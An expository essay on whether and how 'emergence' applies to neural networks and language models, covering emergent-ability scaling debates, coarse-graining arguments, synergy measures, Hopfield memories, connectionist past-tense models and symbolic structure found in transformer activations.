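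Machine-learning researchers often use "emergence" in a sense that involves neither parts and wholes nor coarse-graining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extending the trend from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Typically, performance stays close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. On three-digit addition, according to figures cited by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters (mostly weights) scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion 80 per cent.

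This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside a model. Wei and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have enough layers for a calculation with many steps, or may have room to memorize more facts, and an ability gained either way could count as emergent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from a sudden change in the models, which is in effect the eye-of-the-describer objection. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of a completely correct answer goes from about 1 per cent to 13 and then 66, so scores jump on a test that accepts only perfect answers. According to CSET, when Schaeffer and colleagues gave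 partial credit by counting wrong digits, the improvement was smooth, and they could use it to predict the jump in perfect answers.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could have this effect. They thought it explained the jumps only partly at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick the right label. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) object to scoring multiple-choice questions by the probability a model gives to the correct option, since that ignores how well it tells correct options from incorrect ones. They report that some abilities appear only once training loss falls below a certain level, even on continuous metrics, and propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

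*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve, at a given difficulty, without a minimum number of layers. The choice of metric did not create this threshold, so not every such jump is a mirage. But this doesn't show that the jump in performance on addition problems, or any other well-known example, had a similar cause.

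The dispute was still open in 2026. In January, Rizi compared the multidigit arithmetic that language models gain at sufficient scale to temperature, which is well defined only for large collections of particles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested and presents the jumps alongside smooth curves for the same models. The jumps and the smooth curves can both be accurate, since the metrics behind them may measure different things. CSET notes that an almost correct answer is often of little use, so the abrupt metric may be the one that matters in practice. It also points out that researchers found the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps, so it is uncertain whether they could find the right metric in advance.

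Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but rises steadily on a finer one. Under the coarse-graining definition, the shape of the curve does not determine whether the ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues stress that emergence in their sense can be gradual, and that abrupt improvement can happen without it. For example, an ordinary program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly.

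## The argument that emergence in trained networks needs internal representations

Krakauer and colleagues think that researchers who study language models have mostly misused the word "emergence". In their view a jump in a test score, or an ability that nobody trained a model to have, needs no special term, since ideas such as learning and compression already cover it. Their argument for a stricter use has roughly four steps:

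1. Emergence requires a coarse-graining that predicts what the system will do.
2. Trained networks take in structured information from their data, and training adjusts every component individually. A gas or a crystal takes in nothing comparable, and its large-scale order comes from many similar parts that follow simple rules.
3. A trained network may therefore perform well because training has in effect programmed the performance into it, without any new organisation for a coarse-graining to capture. Behaviour alone cannot rule this out.
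4. So researchers should speak of emergence in a language model only when it succeeds at a task and new coarse-grained representations inside the network are responsible for the success.

The conclusion that emergence in trained networks requires internal representations goes further than the premises support. If behaviour is not enough to show emergence, researchers need evidence from inside the network. But that evidence could be something other than a representation, such as a procedure that the layers carry out or a statistical pattern in the weights. The argument is incomplete without a reason why only representations would count.

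Krakauer and colleagues use different wording in their conclusions, where they ask for coarse-grained variables that explain or predict a model's behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. A scientist might find such variables in a network that represents none of them. Krakauer and colleagues also propose to speak of emergence when a system meets one or more of five conditions, which differ considerably in what they require internally.

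| Condition | What has to happen | Anything internal? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more generic components produces a new organisation with a simpler description | An internal organisation, which need not represent anything |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation with a new description | Not explicitly |
| Compression | The system exploits compressed representations to become more accurate or efficient | Yes, representations that the system uses |
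| Novel bases | The system discovers new basic elements for encoding regularities | Yes, an internal "alphabet" |
| Generalisation | Abilities gained on one task help to solve different tasks | No |

Only compression and novel bases clearly require internal representations. A network that met only the scaling condition would count as emergent under the "one or more" standard but fail the internal-representation requirement.

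### Who uses the coarse-graining

The cases of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues accept outside machine learning do not all involve representations either. They list five from evolved and engineered systems, each with a local mechanism and the global property it produces. Three are flocking, stigmergy (coordination through traces left in the surroundings, as in ant trails), and the stripes and spirals that form when two interacting chemicals spread at different rates. No bird, ant or molecule needs to represent the overall pattern it helps form. The other two are cells in the visual system that act as filters and a network of simple units that can correct errors in what it remembers, and these could reasonably be said to represent something.

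Krakauer and colleagues point out that the global property alone would not justify a claim of emergence in any of these cases. This supports their demand for a mechanism, but the mechanism need not be an internal representation.

Defenders of the requirement could reply that it applies only to language models. They want to explain a model's success at a task, and the model might succeed by recalling a memorised answer, whereas a flock cannot get around an obstacle that way. This is a good reason to check for memorisation. However, a general procedure that worked on new cases would rule out memorisation just as well as finding an internal representation would, even if the network only executed the procedure and represented nothing about it.

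Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the idea of using a coarse-graining, since the user can be an outside observer or the system itself. An engineer uses a coarse-graining to predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature, although no molecule in the gas responds to temperature as such. A thermostat uses one itself, because its sensor averages over an enormous number of collisions and its switch depends only on the average.

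The first premise requires only that an observer can use a coarse-grained description of the system. Krakauer and colleagues explain that emergence matters because such descriptions save effort for the people who use them. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, imperfectly, without tracking every person. The conclusion requires the system itself to use coarse-grained variables, as a thermostat does. The paper describes a system that operates directly on such variables as the strongest evidence of emergence through compression, but this does not make them necessary for every form of emergence.

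Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a criterion that looks at a system's parts without asking what they represent. They start from the information that two parts, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y, and split it into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Riedl and Rosas consider a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome that matters. Synergistic information is available only from both parts together, while redundant information is available from either part. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, and each is up or down at random. You can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both, so all the information about the light is synergistic.

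Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between pairs of attention heads in several language models. They report that synergy was concentrated in the middle layers of trained models and that networks with random weights lacked this pattern. Ablating the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant ones. The measurements used only the overall size of each head's output at each token, so the researchers did not need to know what any head represented.

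The criterion also applies to groups. In an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others there were or what they had guessed, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The group's error still predicted its own later value beyond what the agents' separate contributions could account for. However, synergy can also occur in something as simple as a staircase light, whose state depends on the combination of two switches. Riedl and Rosas can avoid calling the light emergent because they treat synergy as necessary but not sufficient for emergence. They must then explain what else emergence requires.

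### Structure that does not come from the data

Krakauer and colleagues call emergence in physics and chemistry "knowledge-out", because complex order comes out of simple parts and interactions. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed, trained or selected it to do so. They call emergence in organisms, economies and trained networks "knowledge-in", because these systems extract facts and rules from a complex environment. A language model's skill at arithmetic, for instance, may come largely from the worked sums in its training text. In the extreme case, the network would copy every regularity in its surroundings separately, without producing or needing a coarse-grained model.

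They do not claim that training rules out emergence, and their own list would make that claim hard to defend. It includes Craig Reynolds's simulated flocks, and Reynolds chose the three rules to produce flocking. People also build glider guns in the Game of Life on purpose, and a gun that formed by chance would produce the same stream of gliders. If emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts, the history of the parts should not determine whether the whole is emergent.

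If the definition of emergence leaves out history, however, a calculator's addition might count as emergent, because the calculator adds using many small circuits, none of which can add long numbers. Krakauer and colleagues deny that it is emergent. Still, it seems better to accept that a property can be both engineered and emergent than to make the answer depend on what a designer intended. The worry about copying can be restated more usefully as the question of whether training fixed each case separately or produced an organisation from which many cases follow.

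The second premise also gives an incomplete picture of training. Krakauer and colleagues see no obvious "free" structure in knowledge-in systems of the kind that atoms produce when they form a crystal. Yet although training gives each weight its own value, it changes all of them by the same rule. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) treats a shared update rule as one of the constraints a process must meet to produce emergence in the word's original sense, global order that grows from local interaction. The standard rule for training a network is

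w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, studied this process much as physicists study interacting particles, and found structure that did not depend on the data.

Their particles are the network's units. They define the connectivity r of a unit as its share of all the weight coming into its layer multiplied by its share of all the weight going out, ignoring signs. Starting from the training rule, they derived an approximate equation for how connectivity changes early in training. Slightly rearranged, the equation for unit j is

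drⱼ/dt ≈ rⱼ (cⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ√rᵢ).

Here cⱼ is the unit's own growth rate, which depends on the neighbouring layers, and the sum is in effect the average growth rate across unit j's layer. If all units are identical, the two terms cancel and nothing changes. But this balance is unstable, because a unit that grows slightly faster than average gains connectivity while the others lose it. The layer therefore divides into strongly and weakly connected units. Strong units also tend to connect to strong units in the next layer, so the theory predicts a channel of heavy connections from input to output, and later in training a regular alternation between wider and narrower layers.

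De Jong and colleagues then trained 500 small networks on each of four data sets: artificial clusters of points, handwritten digits, the quality of white wines, and Californian house prices. The part they studied had ten hidden layers of about ten units each. They removed all weights smaller than average and counted how many units they could still reach by working backwards from the output. In networks with random weights, the count stayed the same from layer to layer. In the trained networks it fell considerably, as expected if the heavy connections ran through a few units in each layer. The theory also predicts that channels will not form if the initial weights vary too much, and the pattern did break down as they increased this variation.

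A channel like this has no content. Much the same pattern appears whether a network has learned about digits or wine, so the pattern cannot represent either. But it is a large-scale order that no single weight has, and an equation describes it using fewer variables than there are weights. This makes it a good candidate for emergence by the coarse-graining standard, and it arises from the training procedure.

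The claim that the pattern is independent of the data needs qualifying, because the pattern seems to depend on training going well, though not on what the network learns. For most of their analysis, de Jong and colleagues kept only networks with above-median accuracy, and those that had learned badly showed no channel. Some networks without channels were still accurate, so channels are not always necessary for success. Since the internal-representation requirement concerns successful performance, its defenders could set the channels aside as a different topic. They would then have to give up the broader claim that representations are the only form emergence can take in a trained network.

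They would also have to explain why other weight patterns count as representations. Krakauer and colleagues call then-unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on double descent persuasive. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger. At the peak of the error, the distribution of certain quantities computed from the weights changes from one mathematical form to another. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability because the change accompanies better performance. They interpret it as a new representational structure, but the statistical pattern they describe does not identify anything the network represents.

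Even where a network forms representations, not everything about them comes from the task. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, fed the activity of 500 units with fixed random connections into a small layer trained to help predict the next value of a chaotic signal. They varied the settings of the fixed part in 100 ways and measured how much the trained layer's encoding of the signal still depended on those settings. On their scale, 0 means the encoding depends on the settings as much as the raw activity does, and 1 means it has no detectable dependence on them. The value rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, with half the increase in roughly the first eight epochs (passes through the training data).

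When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets, leaving no real task to learn, the value still rose to about 0.85. A separate measure compared how well the layer's state predicted its own future with how well the individual units predicted it. This measure recovered from an early dip only in networks trained on the true targets, and reached half its rise around epoch 40. It stayed negative throughout, as expected with so many units, so only its direction of change is informative. The experiment suggests that training can make networks with different parts converge on a representation before they have learned much about the structure of the task.

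### Networks that merge their own states

Recurrent networks match the requirement much more closely. They read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. One network with 100 units learned from all sequences of up to ten symbols. A network trained on such short sequences still answered correctly for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

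To see how this happened, van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct hidden state as a state of an abstract machine and recorded where each input symbol led. Early in training, the network developed a separate state for every sequence in the data, which amounts to memorisation because nothing connects the answer for 0110 with the answer for 1010. States began to merge around the time the training loss reached zero. Eventually there were few enough that every further symbol led to an existing state, and the network then worked for sequences of any length.

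The proposed explanation is that if two sequences require the same answers from then on, and one already leads to the right answer, training can improve the other by moving its hidden state closer to the first one's. This also brings their outputs closer, because small changes in the hidden state produce small changes in the output. States that require different answers have to stay apart. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all possible future outputs.

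These mergers satisfy the coarse-graining condition from the cellular automata, with an input added. If π(s) is the hidden state that the network reaches after a sequence s, then for any next symbol x

π(sx) = G(π(s), x).

Under rule 128, only the observer merged the cells into pairs. The recurrent network no longer has the earlier symbols, so its next step has to work from the merged state alone. The network itself therefore uses the coarse-graining, as Krakauer and colleagues require.

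The result also answers the worry about copying, because a table of answers for short sequences could not produce the right answers for sequences a thousand times longer. But representations are only part of the explanation. The network has hidden states that amount to "odd so far" and "even so far", but no state with the content "switch whenever a 1 arrives". In Cummins's terms, the network executes that rule rather than represents it.

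The learned machine had many more states than the two the task needs, although van Rossem and Saxe could reduce it to those two by merging states that behaved identically. Networks with too little data or large initial weights did not learn such a machine. They fitted the training sequences but guessed at chance level on sequences of 100 symbols. The boundary between learning a machine and failing to learn one was sharp.

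The account may also apply less well to language models. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, so it does not have to compress them into a single state. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on modular subtraction (subtraction on a clock face), they found no clear merging in its hidden layer, though its attention patterns split and then merged.

Internal structure in a transformer can also improve gradually. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, on sequences of the letters A, B and C. The program that generated the letters moved at random between three hidden states, and the letters gave only partial clues to the current state. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they correspond to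 a point in a triangle, and that point contains everything the ideal predictor needs from the preceding letters.

Farrugia-Roberts used a linear probe to recover this point from the final layer's activations. Over 10 million training steps, the probe's error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training divided the error by about the same factor. The network's excess prediction error, the part that an ideal predictor would avoid, fell in roughly the same way. The triangle became sharper gradually, with no particular step at which it appeared.

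Krakauer and colleagues allow for gradual emergence, but they speak of new representations that have formed, and a curve of this kind has no obvious point at which one has formed. The curve may not even end at the ideal. When Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling, rose again and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the ideal probabilities exactly, so the network may have passed close to the ideal on its way to a nearby substitute. Farrugia-Roberts used a simple model of this process to predict the levelling-off before it appeared, although the model did not fit the numbers closely. The study shows only that the two errors fell together. Testing whether the better representation caused the better predictions would require interventions like those carried out on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves in the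 board game Othello.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, and the demand for internal coarse-grainings is better founded for intelligence. An emergent capability is success of a particular kind that results from a new internal organisation. A system has emergent intelligence if it uses coarse-grainings internally to solve many kinds of problem, often by adapting a solution from one field to another with small changes. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists have applied to gravity, electric charge, sound and light. Intelligence in this sense does "more with less", while a collection of specialised calculators does "more with more". Because the definition requires internal use, an observer's coarse-graining is not enough to meet it.

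Krakauer and colleagues also have in mind an experiment in which monkeys and people learn by trial and error which symbols go together in each of two contexts. A characteristic pattern then forms in the activity of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. People can form the same pattern within minutes if someone explains the task. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything like this in a language model. Instructions in a prompt change a model's activations, so a fair test would compare that change with the one that long training on the same task produces.

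Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that the paper's standard for intelligence would exclude most human thought. In a study by Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Participants had read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, but in one version of the experiment only 3 of 15 found the solution without a hint. Experts fare little better outside their specialities. Neurologists do badly on heart cases, and skilled bridge players adapt to arbitrary rule changes less easily than novices.

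Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly "more with more", and that a machine made of millions of specialised modules could be generally intelligent too. This is a strong objection to treating analogy as the mark of intelligence, but a weaker one to the requirement for emergent capability, because a skill can be narrow and still depend on compression. Kilov notes that chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. A natural explanation is that they remember real positions as familiar groups of pieces, which would be a coarse-graining of the board.

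Krakauer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models show emergent capability at best, and that there was little reason to expect intelligence from them. They compared the models' abilities to a calculator's and suggested that the models would be most useful for problems that need brute force. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes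 the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

The comparison with calculators now looks badly out of date as a description of what these systems can do. No model could have recalled a counterexample that nobody had found, and Tao's remark is evidence against blind search. But the results do not show whether the models rely on a few general ideas or a very large number of special techniques. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century, which hardly suggests economy, although human mathematicians had also spent many years on the problem. Under the third premise of the original argument, success cannot show what kind of structure produced it. For the same reason, Krakauer and colleagues cannot infer from how developers train language models that the right kind of structure is missing.

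The neurobiologist Gilestro calls conceding a performance while denying that it is evidence of intelligence the "mimicry trap", and finds it in debates about animals and disfavoured groups of people as well as machines. Krakauer and colleagues can avoid the trap if they say which findings would change their minds, and their definition suggests a test. Researchers could look for components that are active when a model works on problems from several distant fields, and ablate them. If the model then got worse in all those fields, and by more than it did after random damage of the same size, that would be evidence of shared ideas. If researchers found only components whose loss affected a single field, the model would look more like Kilov's collection of specialists.

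## What it means for a structure to be stored

It is hard to say where a network stores a rule or a map, because "stored" has at least four senses. They differ in what an engineer would have to do to remove the structure. In the weakest sense, the structure appears only in the output, and "stored" just means that something in the system produces it.

| Sense of "stored" | Example | How to remove the structure |
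|---|---|---|
| A distinct item | A goal in CHESS's memory | Delete the item |
| A pattern spread over shared weights | A memory in the four-unit network below | Change many weights, perhaps harming other contents |
| A state built during a run | A map that a language model forms from its prompt | Clear the prompt or overwrite the activations |
| A regularity only in the output | Early queen moves that strong opponents provoke | Change the combination that produces it |

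A structure can be stored in one of these senses but not in another, so failing to find it as a distinct item does little to show whether it is stored in the others.

### A memory in four units

*Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that recalls a whole memory from any large enough part of it. Every unit has the value 1 or −1 and is connected to every other unit. To store a pattern, we set the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in that pattern. To recall it, we start the network from a damaged version of the pattern and let the units update one at a time. Each unit takes the weighted sum of the other units' values and becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

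Suppose four units store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), and we start from (1, −1, 1, 1), where the last unit is wrong. Unit 4 receives

(−1)(1) + (1)(−1) + (−1)(1) = −3,

so it flips to −1, which restores the pattern. The other three units receive 1, −1 and 1, which agree with the values they already have, so they would not have changed even if they had updated first.

Hopfield's analysis uses a quantity called energy, which measures how badly the units fit the weights:

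E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their current values. The sum counts every pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that. The energy is therefore the negative of the total contribution of the six pairs.

| Pair of units | Weight | Contribution at the start | Contribution after unit 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
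| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Energy** | | **0** | **−6** |

Updating a unit never raises the energy, so the network always settles into a stable state. The memory is a stable state of the whole network, and no single unit contains it.

With only one pattern in the network, every weight belongs to that pattern. To store a second one, (1, 1, −1, −1), we add its products to the existing weights. Four of the six weights cancel to 0, and the other two, between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3, become −2. A state is now stable as long as units 1 and 4 differ and units 2 and 3 differ. Both patterns meet these conditions, so both are stable, but no weight belongs to only one of them.

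However, four units are too few to recall two memories reliably. From (1, −1, 1, 1), the network still reaches the first pattern if unit 4 updates before unit 1. If unit 1 updates first, the network ends in (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is neither of the stored patterns.

### Stable states that nobody stored

Unstored states of this kind appear even with a single memory. In the original network, the mirror image of the stored pattern is (−1, 1, −1, 1). Reversing every unit leaves the product of each pair unchanged, so the energy is again −6. Each unit receives an input of 3 or −3 that matches its own sign, so it doesn't change. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Hopfield model* derives the same result for a single pattern in a network of any size. If we start our network with three units wrong, it settles in the mirror image. With two units wrong, it can settle in either pattern, depending on which unit updates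 first.

It would be odd to say that we stored the mirror image, since we never presented it to the network. But if we had stored it instead, we would have produced the same six weights. The two cases differ only in the network's history, so nobody could tell by examining the network which pattern we had used.

"Stored" can therefore describe how a structure got into a network or what the weights do now, and either can be true without the other. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) calls a learned state forgotten if it does not become stable. A stable state that nobody taught the network may be spurious, and many spurious states are mixtures of learned ones. Hopfield (1983) found that these spurious memories arise as a side effect of learning. Starting the network from noise and applying the learning rule with its sign reversed made them less of a problem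 and improved access to the real memories.

Only a network's present weights matter for predicting what it will do. A complete record of the patterns taught to a Hopfield network would not list all the states in which it can settle. For example, the network can also settle in the mirror image of a taught pattern, with every unit's value flipped, even if it was never taught that image. This is a small counterexample to the idea that structure in a trained network must be a copy of something in its training data.

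### Rules and schemata without entries

McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, builds a much broader argument on Hopfield's kind of memory. Many cognitive scientists had explained thought as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. McClelland, a psychologist who had helped develop the rival network models, argues that rules and categories are approximate descriptions of what many simpler processes do together. He says the same of schemata, which are bodies of general knowledge about a kind of thing, such as what a kitchen usually contains.

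An early example is the letter-perception model that McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. Each familiar word has its own unit. When the model receives a made-up string like "mave", the units for similar words, such as "gave" and "have", become partly active and strengthen the activation of the letters they share with it. The model therefore identifies letters more easily in strings that look like English, although it contains no spelling rules. McClelland doubts that a consistent set of such rules exists. Words like "give" and "have" got their final "e" because scribes once used a script that did not distinguish "v" from "n".

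In this model the words are distinct items, and only the spelling regularity lacks an entry of its own. Rumelhart's model of rooms, from a few years later, has no entries for the items either. Its units stand for features such as ovens, beds and sofas, and its weights reflect how often these occur together in rooms that Rumelhart and his secretary knew. If someone switches on "bed" and "dresser", the network settles into a state that represents a typical bedroom, though it has no unit for bedrooms. It can also handle unusual combinations. In the network, a sofa fits better into a bedroom than into a kitchen, and curtains usually improve a room only if it has a window.

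The best-known case is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense. It takes the sound of a verb and produces the sound of its past tense. The same weights handle "walk" and "keep", with no rule for adding "-ed" and no separate list of exceptions. McClelland thinks this suits English better than a strict division between rule and exceptions, because many exceptions are nearly regular. "Kept" ends in the same sound as "walked", and it resembles "slept" and "wept".

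A model can store a rule or a schema without having a separate entry for it. McClelland says that Hopfield's memories can't be found stored separately in any part of the system, but the system may still store them together. The weights of the room model keep their information about bedrooms between runs, which is storage in any ordinary sense. The bedroom schema is emergent, because no unit contains it, but it is also stored, because the weights determine it. The spelling regularity is a better example of structure without storage, because the model stores a set of words, not the regularity itself.

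### The past tense and the order of thoughts

In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince fiercely criticized the past-tense model, pointing out that a verb's past tense does not depend only on its sound. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A model that receives only the sound has to give both verbs the same past tense. Baseball commentators also say that a batter "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly". Pinker and Prince concluded that speakers need entries for words, and rules that apply to them.

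Pinker and Prince also questioned one of the model's apparent successes. Many children say "went" correctly, then go through a period of saying "goed", and later return to "went". The model followed a similar pattern, but its designers had first trained it on a handful of common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added hundreds of mostly regular ones. Pinker and Prince argued that this change in the training data had caused the pattern, and that children experience no such change.

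McClelland replies that the faults lay in details of the early models and that later versions corrected most of them. Homophones only partly support that reply. If a designer adds information about meaning to the input, a network can treat "ring" and "wring" differently. The network still needs some way to identify the word, as Pinker and Prince said, but it does not need a rule for "-ed". Homophones are therefore better evidence for stored words than for stored rules.

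In the same year Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a more general objection, which does not depend on the details of any model:

1. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A symbolic theory explains this. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different order, and the processes of thinking respond to the parts and their order.
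3. Someone could build a network of associations that had one of these abilities without the other, so being such a network does not explain why people have both.
4. If a network does contain parts that can change places, and it processes them accordingly, then it implements a symbol system, and the symbolic theory was right after all.

Saying that the network's knowledge is spread over its weights does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who require only that the parts be real and affect processing, not that each have its own location. Emergentists could reply that people acquire both abilities because they learn from a language that uses names in both positions. That may be true, but it does not explain what learning produces, and under the fourth premise learning must produce symbols. Researchers can investigate whether trained networks have movable parts.

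### Symbolic structure in the activations

A network's activations are lists of numbers, and it is not obvious how such a list could keep track of order. If a network simply added a vector for "cats", one for "chase" and one for "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It combines each word or other element, called a filler, with a vector for its position, called a role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table with every number in f multiplied by every number in r. Adding up these tables gives the representation of the whole:

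W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so it may not look structured to a human reader. "Cats" now contributes something different as a subject than as an object.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary networks learn representations of this form without being designed to. They trained a second model, restricted to the formula above, to imitate a network's vectors. They then replaced the originals with these imitations and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters were still right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten runs when the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends. When every letter had the same role, the imitation was poor. A single role was enough for networks that sort letters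 alphabetically, because the original order is irrelevant to that task.

The largest experiment used GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. Replacing the model's vectors for the varying parts of the input, in every layer, lowered its accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points. The researchers then edited the vectors to change the input they represented. For −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, they subtracted the contribution of 3 in its position and added that of 8, so the model should answer −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Another edit moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model continued as it would have from "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

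Editing the vectors at a word or number's own place in the text was usually almost enough to replace it. Moving something to a new position worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other words. Even these symbol-like parts are therefore states that the model builds while it reads, and they overlap in the same numbers instead of being distinct items like lines in a database.

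McCoy and colleagues side with neither camp and defend Smolensky's limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without realising them exactly. In an experiment whose results fit this view especially well, they trained another network to reconstruct a complex sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. The network reproduced 71 per cent of the sentences exactly from vectors in a middle layer of GPT-OSS. When given the symbolic imitations of those vectors, which it had never trained on, it reproduced 96 per cent. The researchers infer that the original vectors contain the same structure with noise added.

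The study clearly supports the symbolic side on one point. For these six tasks, the symbolic description is not misleading, since researchers can use it to work out how to change a vector and predict what the model will then do. McClelland and colleagues had called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading" in a 2010 paper. The study supports the emergentists on the origin of the structure, because the networks learned it. However, the training data came from people who use language and arithmetic, so the result does not show that symbols would appear without symbol users.

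The study gives less support to stored rules because it examines the form of the representations. McCoy and colleagues leave for later work how a network produces them and how later layers use them. A model could represent subject and verb as separate parts and still form the past tense without anything like a rule for "-ed". The researchers also chose tasks that people already analyse with symbols and supplied the possible roles themselves.

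The structure also doesn't guarantee that a network can recombine the parts in new ways, which is the flexibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may form structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

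### Maps built from a prompt

A language model can also form a structure that was not in its training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. For each word, they averaged the model's recent activations and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After about 1,400 words, the plot resembled the grid.

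To measure the resemblance, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity, also called an energy, fell as the list grew longer and reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at continuing the list with a permitted word.

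The weights did not change during any of this, so they do not store the grid, only whatever enables the model to form such maps. Structure learned in training can coexist with structure formed from the prompt. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday ring, which the model had learned in training, remained in the two strongest directions of the activations, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With a long enough list, the model still followed the new order.

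The model may use its map to choose the next word, or it may find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Park and colleagues argue against copying because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model were copying. But they assumed that the model copies perfectly once it has seen a word once or twice, and less reliable copying might fit the accuracy curve better. A preliminary intervention along the main directions of the map affected the model's choices, which is better evidence that the map matters.

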